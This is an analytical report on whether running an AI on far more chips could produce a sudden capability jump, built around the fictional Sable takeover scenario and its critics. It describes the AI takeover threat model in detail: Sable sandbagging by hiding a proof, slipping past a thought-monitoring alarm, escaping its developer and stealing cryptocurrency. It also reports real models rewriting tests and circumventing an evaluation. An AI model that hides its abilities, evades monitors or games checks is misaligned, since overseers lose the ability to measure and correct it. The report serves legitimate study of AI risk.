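# Sudden jumps from inference-time compute: the evidence, and what would justify assuming one in an AI takeover scenario

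## The Sable story and three meanings of a sudden jump

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, uses computing power while its developer is making it and again each time it works on a task. Its performance depends on both. Some accounts of AI takeover, in which an AI system permanently takes control of the world from people, make the strong assumption that running one model on many more machines at once will suddenly make it capable of things its developer had neither measured nor expected. This report calls this the Sable assumption, after the best-known example, a fictional AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book; both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on smarter-than-human AI. If the assumption is true, a company could test a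 model carefully and then make it dangerous by running it on more machines, without changing the model itself. Otherwise, developers will get more warning than they do in the book.

### Computation in training and in use

*Training compute* is the computation a developer uses to make a model. It might take tens of thousands of chips several months, and it produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. *Inference compute*, which many papers call "test-time compute", is the computation used while the finished model works on a task. For example, a few chips might run for ten minutes after a user asks for a proof. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) splits the making of a model into pre-training, in which it learns to predict text, and post-training, which refines it with techniques such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward).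 Deployment, when users get access to the model, comes afterwards.

A developer who scales up pre-training tenfold pays more for every task the model performs, whereas extra inference compute can be limited to the tasks that benefit from it. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler, more intuitive task. A developer with free machines can also scale up inference the same day, while a bigger training run takes months.

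Language models read and write in *tokens*, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word. A model might handle "unbelievable" as "un", "believ" and "able". It generates tokens one after another, and each takes a roughly similar amount of computation, so the number of tokens is a reasonable measure of inference compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions two such measures, the number of tokens a model generates and the number of reasoning paths it explores. A model can use more compute by increasing either one.

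*Sequential scaling* uses more inference compute on one longer line of thought, as when a model writes 50,000 tokens of working on a problem instead of 5,000. *Parallel scaling* uses it on many attempts at the same time, as when a hundred copies of the model each write 5,000 tokens and a checker picks out an answer that works. Sequential scaling is slow because each token has to wait for the one before, but each step can build on all the earlier ones. With parallel scaling, a hundred copies finish about as soon as one would, but no copy can use what another has found unless something connects them.

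Extra tokens are of little use to a model that cannot sustain a line of thought. A *reasoning model* is a language model with extra training in writing out a long chain of thought before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, an ordinary model may answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answers 408. According to *Are More Tokens Rational* (2026), developers fine-tune a model on long worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. For R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, the reward was for correct final answers, so the model learned through training what sort of working leads to them. OpenAI had brought the idea to public notice in September 2024 with its model o1 and a chart, which Ord reproduces, showing the model's score on a difficult mathematics benchmark rising with inference compute. By early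 2026, the practice was widespread among developers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A chain of thought does not have to be in words. A model's internal state consists of vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the model normally reduces that state to a single token before continuing. In *latent reasoning*, also called neuralese, it carries a vector forward instead. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) defines "reasoning model" broadly enough to cover both. The system must be a language model, it must have had significant training in using more than one pass through the network before its final output, and the extra computation must leave an artifact, such as a written chain of thought or a list of internal activations. Coconut, an experimental model that reasons in vectors, meets this definition, and Sable would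 too.

### Sable's sixteen hours

The story opens in the near future, when a company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, a reasoning model with some additions. SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the order of events. The book's own wording is in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes from the makers of a 40-minute video that retells the story. Sable has human-like long-term memory, so it retains what it learns. It can talk in English but mostly reasons in vectors of 16,384 numbers. It also performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law".

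Yudkowsky and Soares describe Sable on 200,000 chips as "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn" than a crowd of people in conversation. When one strand of its thinking finds a useful intermediate result, the others have it too. The book is therefore claiming more than that many separate attempts beat one, which is all a parallel scaling law might otherwise mean. The technique is part of a brand-new training method, and nobody at Galvanic knows in advance what abilities it will produce.

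Galvanic tests Sable on hard mathematics by running it overnight for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which most large AI models run). The problems include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when the book came out. According to SuperSummary, about 13,000 parallel strands of thought work on the mathematics, and all the others gather knowledge and look for better ways to think. In the morning the engineers are pleased to find several modest theorems. Sable could also have proved the Riemann hypothesis but holds back to avoid attention, so Galvanic sees only part of what the night produced. Sable then escapes Galvanic's control.

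In their coda to the story, Yudkowsky and Soares present the techniques behind Sable as speculative illustration and predict only the ending, in which humanity loses. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they chose this setup because it is "plausible and easy to write".

In the Sable story, 200,000 GPUs run for 16 hours, which is 3.2 million GPU-hours, or 365 years of work for one chip. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, the run would cost between $6.4 million and $12.8 million. Those hourly rates suit the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that is still widely rented. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts one-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October. Nvidia's newer B200 was priced at $9.52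 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the same number of GPU-hours would cost about $30 million, though each B200 also does more work than an H100.

Nobody could rent that many chips on the open market for one night. SemiAnalysis found that even 64 were hard to get in the spring of 2026. But AI labs do sign four- or five-year contracts for clusters equivalent to 48,000 of the newest GPUs, and sometimes for larger ones, so Galvanic's 200,000 would take a little over four such contracts. For a company that already held the chips, the main cost would be a night's lost business, so the expense doesn't make the story implausible.

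Then there is the thinking itself. Each GPU produces a hundred vectors a second, which over 57,600 seconds makes 5.76 million per GPU and 1.15 trillion across all of them. If a vector were worth one English word, the book reckons, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to get through the lot. (That is the figure for a round trillion. The exact total gives about 16,400 years.)

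Divided among the 200,000 GPUs, the total comes to thirty days of thinking each, at the same human pace. The $10 million spent on the night might therefore buy something like sixteen thousand years of thought by one mind, or something like a month of thought by each of 200,000 people. Those people could search a great many places, but none of them could follow an argument that takes a year to think through. How close a system gets to the single mind depends on how well its strands pool what they learn, which the book's parallel scaling law stipulates. Even with perfect pooling, if each vector has to wait for the last, the longest unbroken chain of thought that fits into the night is 5.76 million vectors.

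A vector might carry more information than a word, as the book points out. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while a vector of 16,384 16-bit numbers can hold about 262,000. These figures don't show how much of that capacity a model could use.

Chen, Hui and colleagues published a real parallel scaling law in *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025), four months before the book came out. They fed a model up to eight slightly different versions of each input at once and trained it to blend the resulting predictions. The benefit grew with the logarithm of the number of these parallel streams, so going from four to eight helped about as much as going from one to two. In their fit, running *P* streams is equivalent to multiplying the model's parameter count by 1 + *k* log *P*, where the logarithm is natural and *k* is 0.39 for models trained on Python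 code. Eight streams are therefore equivalent to making the model 1.8 times as large. For the largest model they tried, with 4.4 billion parameters, eight streams raised the average score on coding tests from 39.2% to 45.4%.

Extrapolating the formula to 200,000 streams, far beyond the range that Chen and colleagues tested, gives a factor of 5.8. That would be a useful improvement, but much smaller than Sable's. The derivation also shows that the gain depends on how much the streams' errors differ. Streams that all make the same errors add nothing, but if the errors were wholly independent, the avoidable part of the model's prediction error would be inversely proportional to the number of streams. These results don't refute the book's law, because the streams merge at every token instead of working on a problem separately for hours before their results are combined. But the one published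 law of that name doesn't support the story.

### What people mean by a jump

In the Sable story, Galvanic's engineers go home in the evening and come back to a far more capable AI. People in AI would call that a jump, but they use the word for at least three things and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

An invented example helps keep these meanings apart. A *scaling curve* is a measured relation between compute and performance. Suppose that a model's score is the difficulty of the hardest problems it can usually solve, on a scale with no upper limit. The score is 20 + 10 log₁₀(dollars spent on inference), so every tenfold increase in spending adds ten points. The right-hand column shows a different model, which matches the first up to $100,000 and then departs from it.

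| Spending on one run | Score, smooth curve | Score, curve with a break |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | 30 |
| $100 | 40 | 40 |
| $1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 60 | 60 |
| $100,000 | 70 | 70 |
| $1,000,000 | 80 | 110 |
| $10,000,000 | 90 | 150 |

The smooth curve is a straight line on a chart where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies spending by ten. Ord, discussing a chart of this kind for one of Anthropic's models, points out that a straight line means steady gains need exponential growth in tokens. In the table, the ten points between $1,000 and $10,000 cost $9,000, and the ten points between $1 million and $10 million cost $9 million. Progress is therefore slow as long as spending rises slowly.

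Spending can also rise suddenly. Say the company has never put more than $1,000 into a run, and one evening it puts in $10 million, roughly the price of Sable's night. Spending has risen ten-thousandfold, and the score goes from 50 to 90 overnight. Had the budget grown tenfold a year, the same climb would have taken four years. This is a *large step along the curve*: performance rises suddenly because spending does, and it rises by just as much as the known curve predicts. The practical effect can still be dramatic. If proving some famous theorem takes a score of 85, a model that had no real chance the day before can now prove it. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a similar threshold, where a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could make no progress on. Its author is unsure whether the world works that way.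 Ord also notes that gains often level off once inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, in which case the scores in the bottom rows of the invented table are too high.

The right-hand column shows a *break in the curve*. A company that had tested its model up to $100,000 would have drawn the straight line, forecast 90 points for the $10 million run, and got 150. At the earlier rate of improvement, the extra money cannot explain the extra 60 points. Something must work differently in the large run. For example, separate attempts might start to function as one mind once a run reaches a certain size.

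A sudden jump can also mean a *surprise to forecasters*, which depends on what people were paying attention to. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page of the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2021 experts were saying AI would not master human language anytime soon, and that ChatGPT shocked the world a year later. But GPT-3, a close ancestor of ChatGPT, had been open to programmers since 2020, and people who had spent time with it had less reason to be shocked. The same page also cites August 6, 1945, when the world learned of the atomic bomb. The physicists who had watched the test in New Mexico three weeks earlier already knew that such bombs worked. Such surprises are real, and they matter because a government or company that is caught out has no plan ready. But they are weak evidence of a break, because people who haven't been following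 a smooth curve will also be surprised by it.

The Sable story depends on a jump that departs from the scaling curve. A company with a scaling law can run its model on 20, 200 and 2,000 machines, then extrapolate to predict how it will perform on 200,000. If Sable's performance that night had matched such a prediction, Galvanic would have known roughly what to expect before the run and could have taken suitable precautions. A large but predictable gain would fit the plot only if nobody at the company had checked the forecast, which would make it a story about negligence.

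Galvanic's negligence is open to dispute. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers both readers who ask why the company is fairly careful and readers who ask why it is not more careful, while Kraus (2025) complains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that it does no real safety testing. There is also an in-between case, in which the mathematics score rises smoothly along its trend line while another ability, which nobody has plotted, jumps. If that ability was also growing smoothly, cheap tests on smaller runs would have revealed it, and the problem is again negligence. If it was not growing smoothly, its curve did break.

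In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their "best guess" is that there is a qualitative gap somewhere between today's AI and AI that can develop its own technology, but that their argument does not require one. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, calls the parallel scaling technique an extra unjustified assumption. AI in Context left the technique out of its retelling of the Sable story, partly for simplicity and partly because more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. Kraus thinks a sharp discontinuity in machine intelligence "remains far from certain".

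## The case that a large parallel gain is a fair assumption

Yudkowsky was thinking about sudden gains from parallelism four years before the Sable story came out. In September 2021 he debated AI risk with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and replied to comments from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major funder of AI safety research. Tallinn pictured Yudkowsky's view as a pit. An AI that gets near enough to the edge falls in and keeps improving until it is a superintelligence, far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Tallinn thought an AI could fall in by improving itself, but that researchers could also cause the fall just by turning up the settings of a machine-learning experiment.

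Yudkowsky replied by separating two claims, which he held with different confidence. He thought it very probable that a sufficiently capable AI could go on to reach superintelligence. The capability required might be a little above human level, or even below it. His example was the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at high speed, with access to his own source code and able to test changes on copies of himself.

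The second claim, qualified with a "maybe", was that before an AI reaches that level, there may be ranges in which its performance rises a great deal simply because its developer has increased the parallelism, the training time or some other setting. Yudkowsky suggested calling such a range a "slide". He said that a long enough slide ends in the pit, but not how fast a slide would go or whether the AI would go over the edge partway down.

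Sable's night on 200,000 GPUs is a slide in this sense, so the idea behind the Sable assumption dates back to at least 2021. But Yudkowsky offered it only as a possibility and gave no mechanism or probability. He was much more confident about the pit, though Tallinn argued that even its edge can't be arbitrarily sharp, because humans evolved to sit close to it.

Yudkowsky then offered what he called the Law of Earlier Success as a reason to expect slides. Some AI methods improve easily with more resources and others only with great difficulty. The ones that improve easily will tend to do interesting things first, so they are the most likely to carry an AI over the edge.

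To illustrate this selection, suppose that three companies each have a method that scores 40 points in a $1,000 run, and that an AI becomes dangerous at 100 points. The methods differ only in how much a tenfold increase in spending raises the score.

| Gain per tenfold increase in spending | Cost of a run that scores 100 | Score in a $1 million run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $1 quadrillion | 55 |
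| 10 points | $1 billion | 70 |
| 20 points | $1 million | 100 |

The steepest method reaches that level first, by a very large margin. It is still rising fast at that point, and another tenfold increase takes it to 120. Someone who looked at the average method would underestimate how fast progress is once the first dangerous system appears.

This is a good argument for expecting a steep curve, but a weaker one for the Sable assumption, because the resource that matters could just as well be training time or data as the number of machines. The company with the steepest method would presumably have noticed a gain of 20 points with each tenfold increase, which is probably why it kept spending. Yudkowsky's law favours large steps along a curve but gives no particular support to breaks.

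### A slow story on purpose

On its website, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* barely defends parallel scaling itself, remarking only that the setup is plausible and easy to write. It does defend the story's pace, describing the plot as "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" on the page about Sable's expansion after its escape. Yudkowsky and Soares could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable could then have become a superintelligence straight away, and the story could have skipped from the start of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9. They consider that version entirely plausible too, but thought readers would find it less so.

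They argue that real events often fail this test. Besides the atomic bomb and ChatGPT, they cite xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which launched a pornographic anime companion and won a Department of Defense contract while its chatbot was identifying as Adolf Hitler. They say people wouldn't have believed it if they had written that about Galvanic.

So Yudkowsky and Soares see a parallel scaling law as the restrained choice. It makes Sable clever enough to escape one company's control, but Sable still has to work for the rest of the takeover. Readers who already believe that an AI could rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence may well find this modest. The comparison doesn't help other readers much, since it only shows that one disputed assumption is smaller than another.

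The appeal to history has a similar limit. If technology often advances in bursts, a forecast with no bursts is probably wrong, and a scenario writer is entitled to include one. But a general record of surprises doesn't make a jump from parallel computing any likelier than a jump from better training data, or from something nobody has thought of. Sable is a fair example of what a burst might look like, but a planner deciding whether to prepare for this particular burst needs a reason to single it out.

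AI in Context went a little further in the notes to its video, judging that a single mind thinking across hundreds of thousands of GPUs could plausibly exist within a few years. It gave no reason for that estimate in the notes.

### Lumps in a smooth line

Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator and team member who writes as Raemon, gives a fuller argument in *The title is reasonable* (2025). The post defends the book against readers who broadly share its worries but find it overdone. Arnold is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares, and gives the claim in their title only about a 60% chance of being true. But he thinks the Sable story moves at roughly the speed one would expect if today's trends continued for the same reasons, better algorithms and more scaling. When a commenter objected that the story contains a much bigger jump than current trends predict, Arnold was surprised and explained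 why.

Arnold's first reason is that smooth trends are made up of separate advances, and look steady because there are so many of them. Suppose an average year brings a hundred advances at random times, each worth one point. In about two years out of three, the total will be between 90 and 110, and a chart of several years will look smooth. If an average year instead brought four advances worth 25 points each, the long-run trend would be the same, but the yearly total would typically differ from the average by about 50 points. A steady industry trend is therefore compatible with a sudden improvement at one company, especially in a single ability.

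The smooth trend also limits how large the lumps can have been. If single advances had often contributed a big share of all progress, the line would have been uneven. Arnold agrees that they usually aren't that big, but adds that lumps can grow along an exponential trend without looking any different on a logarithmic chart. For example, a lump that adds a tenth of the current level is worth one point when the level is 10 and a hundred points when it is 1,000, yet both look the same size on the chart. The Sable story has no date, so its large lump might come late in such a trend.

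That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a big gain must be a break, but it doesn't establish the size of Sable's gain. To call the night's gain an ordinary lump, we would need to know how capable Sable was the evening before and the next morning, and the story gives no measure of either that could be plotted.

Arnold compares parallel scaling with chain of thought. Both improve a model's results by letting it compute more while it works. He thinks parallel scaling is the sort of thing a company might well try, and that it might well work once researchers had fixed the problems. Yudkowsky and Soares could instead have given Sable a new architecture as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But Arnold thinks lay readers would have found this more magical.

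The comparison is the strongest argument for the Sable assumption. Inference compute became worth buying in bulk only once developers had trained models to reason at length. Copies of a model working in parallel may now be at the stage single models were at before that training. If the copies mostly repeat one another's work, a developer gains little by adding more. But training might teach them to divide a problem and share what they find, and then all the machines the company already owned would become more useful at once.

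So there is a precedent for a training method that opens up a new use for inference compute. The analogy can't settle how large the gain from reasoning was, or whether it had shown up in small trials beforehand, because both have to be measured.

A commenter under another post, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, offers a broader precedent. The post answers Clara Collier's critical review of the book, and Collier objects in the comments that the story depends on a radical discontinuity. The commenter replies that Sable combines three advances (long-term memory, parallel scaling and reasoning in vectors) and that one could describe the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in much the same way. GPT-5 could use tools such as web search and running code, had learned to reason on a scratchpad through reinforcement learning, and got much of its training data from another AI. The commenter guesses that these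 advances first worked together in one large training run that went on for weeks with little supervision.

They may have, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and in between OpenAI released tool use and then o1, so people outside the company saw the pieces arrive one at a time. The commenter also grants that reality will probably be more continuous than the story, and that the story might be at the 80th percentile of weirdness given current trends. It is reasonable for a scenario to be that weird if its readers know it is.

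### Scaling up faster than the safeguards

Arnold also argues that after companies prove a technique with a small amount of compute, they tend to scale it up by at least a factor of two, and often by more. Sometimes, Arnold says, the resulting gain will be too much for safeguards that the company has scaled up alongside the technique. It is hard to predict when this will happen, and many companies are scaling up many things.

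The number of attempts matters a lot. Suppose one scale-up in a hundred produces a system too capable for its safeguards, and the industry carries out fifty a year. The chance of at least one failure is then about 39% in the first year and 63% over two years, even though each company could truthfully say its next run was 99% likely to be fine. Nobody has measured the real rate. Still, this argument is stronger than a defence of Sable alone because it doesn't need any particular jump to be likely.

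Sable's escape may not need a large jump either. Galvanic has half a dozen safeguards, all of which worked on earlier models. During the night, Sable develops so many new ways of thinking that its thoughts are in something like a different language, and an alarm fails to go off when it should. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an alarm that detects thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. It might still work if the thinker switched from English to Spanish, but not if the thinker started to reason about electricity. Another commenter points out that a change that scrambled Sable's reasoning without making it more capable could have defeated the alarm just as well. This makes the escape more believable and less dependent on the parallel gain.

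If the gain does have to be large, the factor of two makes it harder to justify. Going from 20 GPUs to 200,000 takes more than thirteen doublings, so a company that started at 20 and doubled each time would have fourteen sets of results before the final run. Increasing tenfold each time would still give it four. Arnold himself expects Galvanic to run Sable on less compute first, and critics of the story add that the first version of the technique would probably work badly. For the transformation to happen overnight, the last step would have to improve the model far more than the earlier ones did. Under the only published parallel scaling law, which Chen and colleagues measured, it would improve the model less. Even if the formula held at that scale, going from 100,000 streams to 200,000 would be equivalent to making the model about 5% larger.

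One reply to Collier avoids this problem by arguing that little about Sable is new. Like earlier models, Sable tries things until something works. Recent versions of Claude rewrote tests to pass them, and OpenAI's o3 got around an evaluation that its designers had accidentally made unsolvable. On this account, Sable has the same tendencies, a few general upgrades and much more computing power to think with. That is plausible, but it describes a large step along the curve, and Galvanic's engineers could have predicted such a step.

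The defenders do argue that an AI's power could surprise its developers, because nobody can see inside the training process. Arnold takes the book's warning about AI built with anything like current techniques to mean techniques with a lot of opaque training, where developers can't make even a decently confident guess about how powerful the result of the next training run will be. Galvanic is in this position because its training method is brand new.

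But that uncertainty is greatest on the day training ends, and Galvanic could reduce it the same afternoon by trying the finished model on a few machines. The company still wouldn't know the effect of adding more machines, but opaque training less obviously explains why that effect would be a surprise. A model that concealed its abilities in the small tests could keep the company from learning about them. In the book, though, Sable decides during the big run to hold back its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by which point it is already capable enough to find one.

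## The case that the assumption is unjustified

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says he is no expert and doesn't think a technique like Sable's parallel scaling exists yet, but he calls it "not especially implausible". He objects to its effect on the plot.

Moderates like Alexander expect many competing AIs to improve gradually over several years. In the view he attributes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a single AI flips from safe to dangerous at a particular moment. Parallel scaling moves the story from the first scenario to the second. Alexander says it feels like a deus ex machina, because the new technology happens to have exactly the properties that would make Yudkowsky and Soares right.

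He argues that if they think parallel scaling is likely, they should have spent more time justifying it, because it is their main disagreement with everyone else. If they don't think it's likely, he can't see why they introduced it "besides to rig the game in their favor".

Alexander blames the same assumption for the rest of the plot. Galvanic plans to run the large version of Sable for only sixteen hours and then release a much weaker one, so Sable has to smuggle its new goals into the weaker version. Later it steals cryptocurrency, runs a secret copy of itself in the cloud and makes a bioweapon. Each twist gives readers another chance to stop believing the story. Alexander prefers *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario from 2025 that he helped write. Its AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing, acquiring goals its developer didn't intend. The company releases it for the usual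 commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy bit by bit because that makes economic sense.

Alexander has a rival story to promote, and he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25%, while he thinks the Institute's figure is around 95 to 99%. But people on the other side take his criticism seriously. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, for example, says his review did a reasonable job of finding the real disagreements.

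The dilemma is a good objection, but Yudkowsky and Soares can answer it. They have only called the setup plausible, and they could fairly use it as an example of something broader that they think is likely, such as one AI pulling far ahead by whatever means. Alexander suspects they do believe this, though he has argued with them about it and still doesn't understand why. He refers readers to their writing on the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour does not. If he is right about what they believe, the broader claim needs defending, and the Sable story only illustrates it.

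In *The title is reasonable*, Arnold explains the drama differently. In *AI 2027*, people voluntarily give the AI power. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that an AI could win even if people didn't, so Sable needs more steps. A hard case like this can be very persuasive, but only if the AI gets no unusual help. Sable faces extra obstacles but also gets an unexplained gain in ability large enough to overcome them.

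### Greenblatt's objections

The most detailed criticism of the assumption is in the comments under Arnold's post. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote there that the story has much more discontinuity (departure from the existing trend) than he expects, and he gave five reasons.

He begins with Galvanic's engineers, who are impressed by some modest theorems from a model that could comfortably have proved the Riemann hypothesis. He says this probably requires a big jump in ability. The alternative is that AIs have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, and more so with each generation. If every model had held back to the same degree, Sable's predecessors would also have been far better than they looked, and one of them might have escaped first.

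Weaker results came first when Claude, the AI made by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In August, a request to attack the hypothesis had yielded only a partial result, which Anthropic published. The hypothesis places certain zeros of a function exactly on a line, and AI had shown before the full proof that they are at most 3/8 away from it (Scott Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof still surprised forecasters. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2035 just before the announcement. But anyone who followed the mathematics had seen AI getting closer, while nobody at Galvanic had seen any such progress.

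Greenblatt also finds it strange that the world around Sable has changed so little. By his estimate, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis for about $3 million of computing. At the $2 to $4 per GPU-hour he assumes, the whole night would cost two to four times as much, but his point still holds. An AI that good at mathematics should be very useful for other work too. Somewhat weaker AIs should already have changed a good deal, perhaps including safety research, yet little of this appears in the story beyond the safeguards Galvanic developed by studying those weaker AIs.

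He allows that Sable might be much better at mathematics than at anything else, though the book doesn't present it that way. That possibility now looks more realistic than it did in 2025. Snider (2026) argues in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that AI reached superhuman research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world. A Sable with such uneven abilities would explain why the world looks so normal, but it would also have trouble taking over, because that requires hacking, manipulation and biology as well as mathematics.

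Greenblatt expects companies to find a poor version of parallel scaling before a good one. A version that helps only a little is still worth running on more machines, so a company would do that instead of waiting for something better. It would also have to tune the settings and do other experiments before committing a whole cluster to the method. By the time a really good version arrived, the company's engineers would have seen several worse ones and have some idea of how it was likely to improve. In the book, it arrives as a single large breakthrough. A method that did nothing until its last component was in place could arrive that way, but Greenblatt doesn't think this is usual.

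He also complains that Galvanic hardly measures anything. It doesn't appear to test Sable's abilities seriously before deploying it, or to work out the scaling law on fewer machines. Sixteen-hour trials on 20, 200 and 2,000 GPUs would together take 35,520 GPU-hours, about 1% of what the full run uses, and cost between $71,000 and $142,000 at Greenblatt's rates. The omission is even odder because Galvanic takes other precautions, such as forbidding Sable to improve itself and having a smaller AI check that it doesn't.

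Finally, no other AI does anything that matters in the story. Greenblatt would expect several systems at about Sable's level, especially since AI progress halts for a long time in the story. Sable sabotages rival companies after its escape, which helps explain why they don't catch up, but not why none of them was close on the night of the big run.

Greenblatt thinks there is roughly a 15% chance that real events will be at least as discontinuous as those in the book's Sable story, and about a 35% chance that they will be at least as discontinuous as those in *AI 2027*. He distinguishes discontinuity from speed, since progress can be very fast without departing from its trend.

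These numbers are offhand, but they show the two sides are closer than they sound. The commenter who defended the book placed it at the 80th percentile of weirdness, which is still in the weirdest 20%. Greenblatt also accepts Arnold's point that progress comes in lumps, and agrees that a company might discover something new and scale it up quickly. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares had a reasonable motive for leaving out rival AIs and other complications, which was to make the story easier to write. He doesn't claim a more continuous version would be safe.

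A 15% chance of something this dangerous is well worth preparing for. But Greenblatt's figure covers discontinuities of every kind, including those caused by a much better training method or a new architecture. The chance of a sudden jump from parallel scaling must be lower, and he doesn't estimate it.

### What an extra assumption costs

Each independent assumption in a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a takeover story depends on four independent events, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. If it also needs a sudden parallel gain with a 10% chance, the total falls to about 0.6%. Yet the added detail can make the story seem more likely to readers, because it makes the story easier to picture.

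*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the book relies on unfalsifiable stories instead of evidence. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and the Sable story takes up one of the book's three parts. In a comment on *The title is reasonable*, 1a3orn makes a similar point about how an AI might settle on its goals. People can invent a great many stories at that level of abstraction, and having a gloomy one in mind doesn't make it more probable.

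Most of Greenblatt's five objections, though, follow from a single assumption, as Alexander says. If parallel scaling suddenly works very well, then Sable's predecessors were much weaker, so the world hasn't changed much, the engineers don't expect a great deal and companies without the technique are far behind. Only the failure to measure needs its own explanation. The story is therefore less improbable than a list of its oddities suggests, and it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Doing that with a 30% chance for each of the five would give the story a probability of about 0.2%.

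*AI 2027* also makes many assumptions, and Arnold thinks it would sound about as outlandish as the Sable story if it were as detailed. But its writers could change most of the details and still have a story about gradual loss of control. Without the parallel gain, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to rewrite the night on which the rest of their story depends.

Alexander doesn't think chaining assumptions together works as an argument against AI danger in general. He says it is hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10% chance of the full nightmare in the next decade. The probability of a catastrophe is the total for all the ways it could happen. Forty mutually exclusive stories with a 0.6% chance each would add up to about 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending, and Sable is one path to it, so their best reply is that an unlikely story can fairly illustrate a likely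 danger.

How much this helps depends on which other paths Sable represents. If it represents every path to an AI takeover, many of them don't involve parallel scaling. In the video by AI in Context, Sable runs as many separate copies that reason in words, and retrains itself directly. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* describes another possibility, in which a model improves gradually but quickly goes from sometimes succeeding at a dangerous task to succeeding reliably.

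Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Such paths support the book's ending, but they don't make the Sable assumption more likely, because they don't depend on it.

Sable might instead represent only the paths on which one AI suddenly jumps ahead. In that case, their combined probability can't be higher than the probability of such a jump, however many paths there are. Arnold praises the book for showing that if people block some of Sable's options, it still has others and will probably try them all. Suppose that after the jump it has six independent ways to take over, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then about 98%. But if the jump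 has only a 10% chance of happening, the chance of a jump followed by a takeover is just under 10%.

Arnold has another argument that might raise that limit. It comes from an exchange with Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, about whether an AI like Sable would turn against its developer. Panickssery agreed that each step in Arnold's account could occur but saw no reason to think any of them particularly likely. Arnold replied that something will probably happen eventually if it can happen, some process is pushing towards it and nothing is pushing the other way. Panickssery answered that people are also trying to build a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone, and no law of physics forbids that either, so the same reasoning would show that a safe one is coming.

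Arnold's rule applies better to parallel scaling than to an AI's goals. Companies want more from the machines they already own, and few people are trying to stop them, so somebody may well find a way to make thousands of copies of an AI think together effectively. But Arnold doesn't apply the rule to the near future, and the rule gives no reason to expect the gain to come all at once. If many companies are working on the problem and each will pay for a small improvement, somebody will probably sell a mediocre version first.

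## How measured capability rises with inference compute

If a developer does sell a mediocre version of parallel scaling first, it can plot the results and extrapolate from them, as developers and outside testers already do for ordinary reasoning models. Most of the curves they have published since 2024 are for a single model working longer on one task. Performance tends to rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, and many of the curves eventually flatten.

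### o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, contains two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a fifteen-question exam for strong American high school mathematics students. One chart, which Ord reproduces, plots accuracy against inference compute, and the other plots it against the compute used for reinforcement learning. In both, the horizontal axis is logarithmic and the points lie close to a rising straight line.

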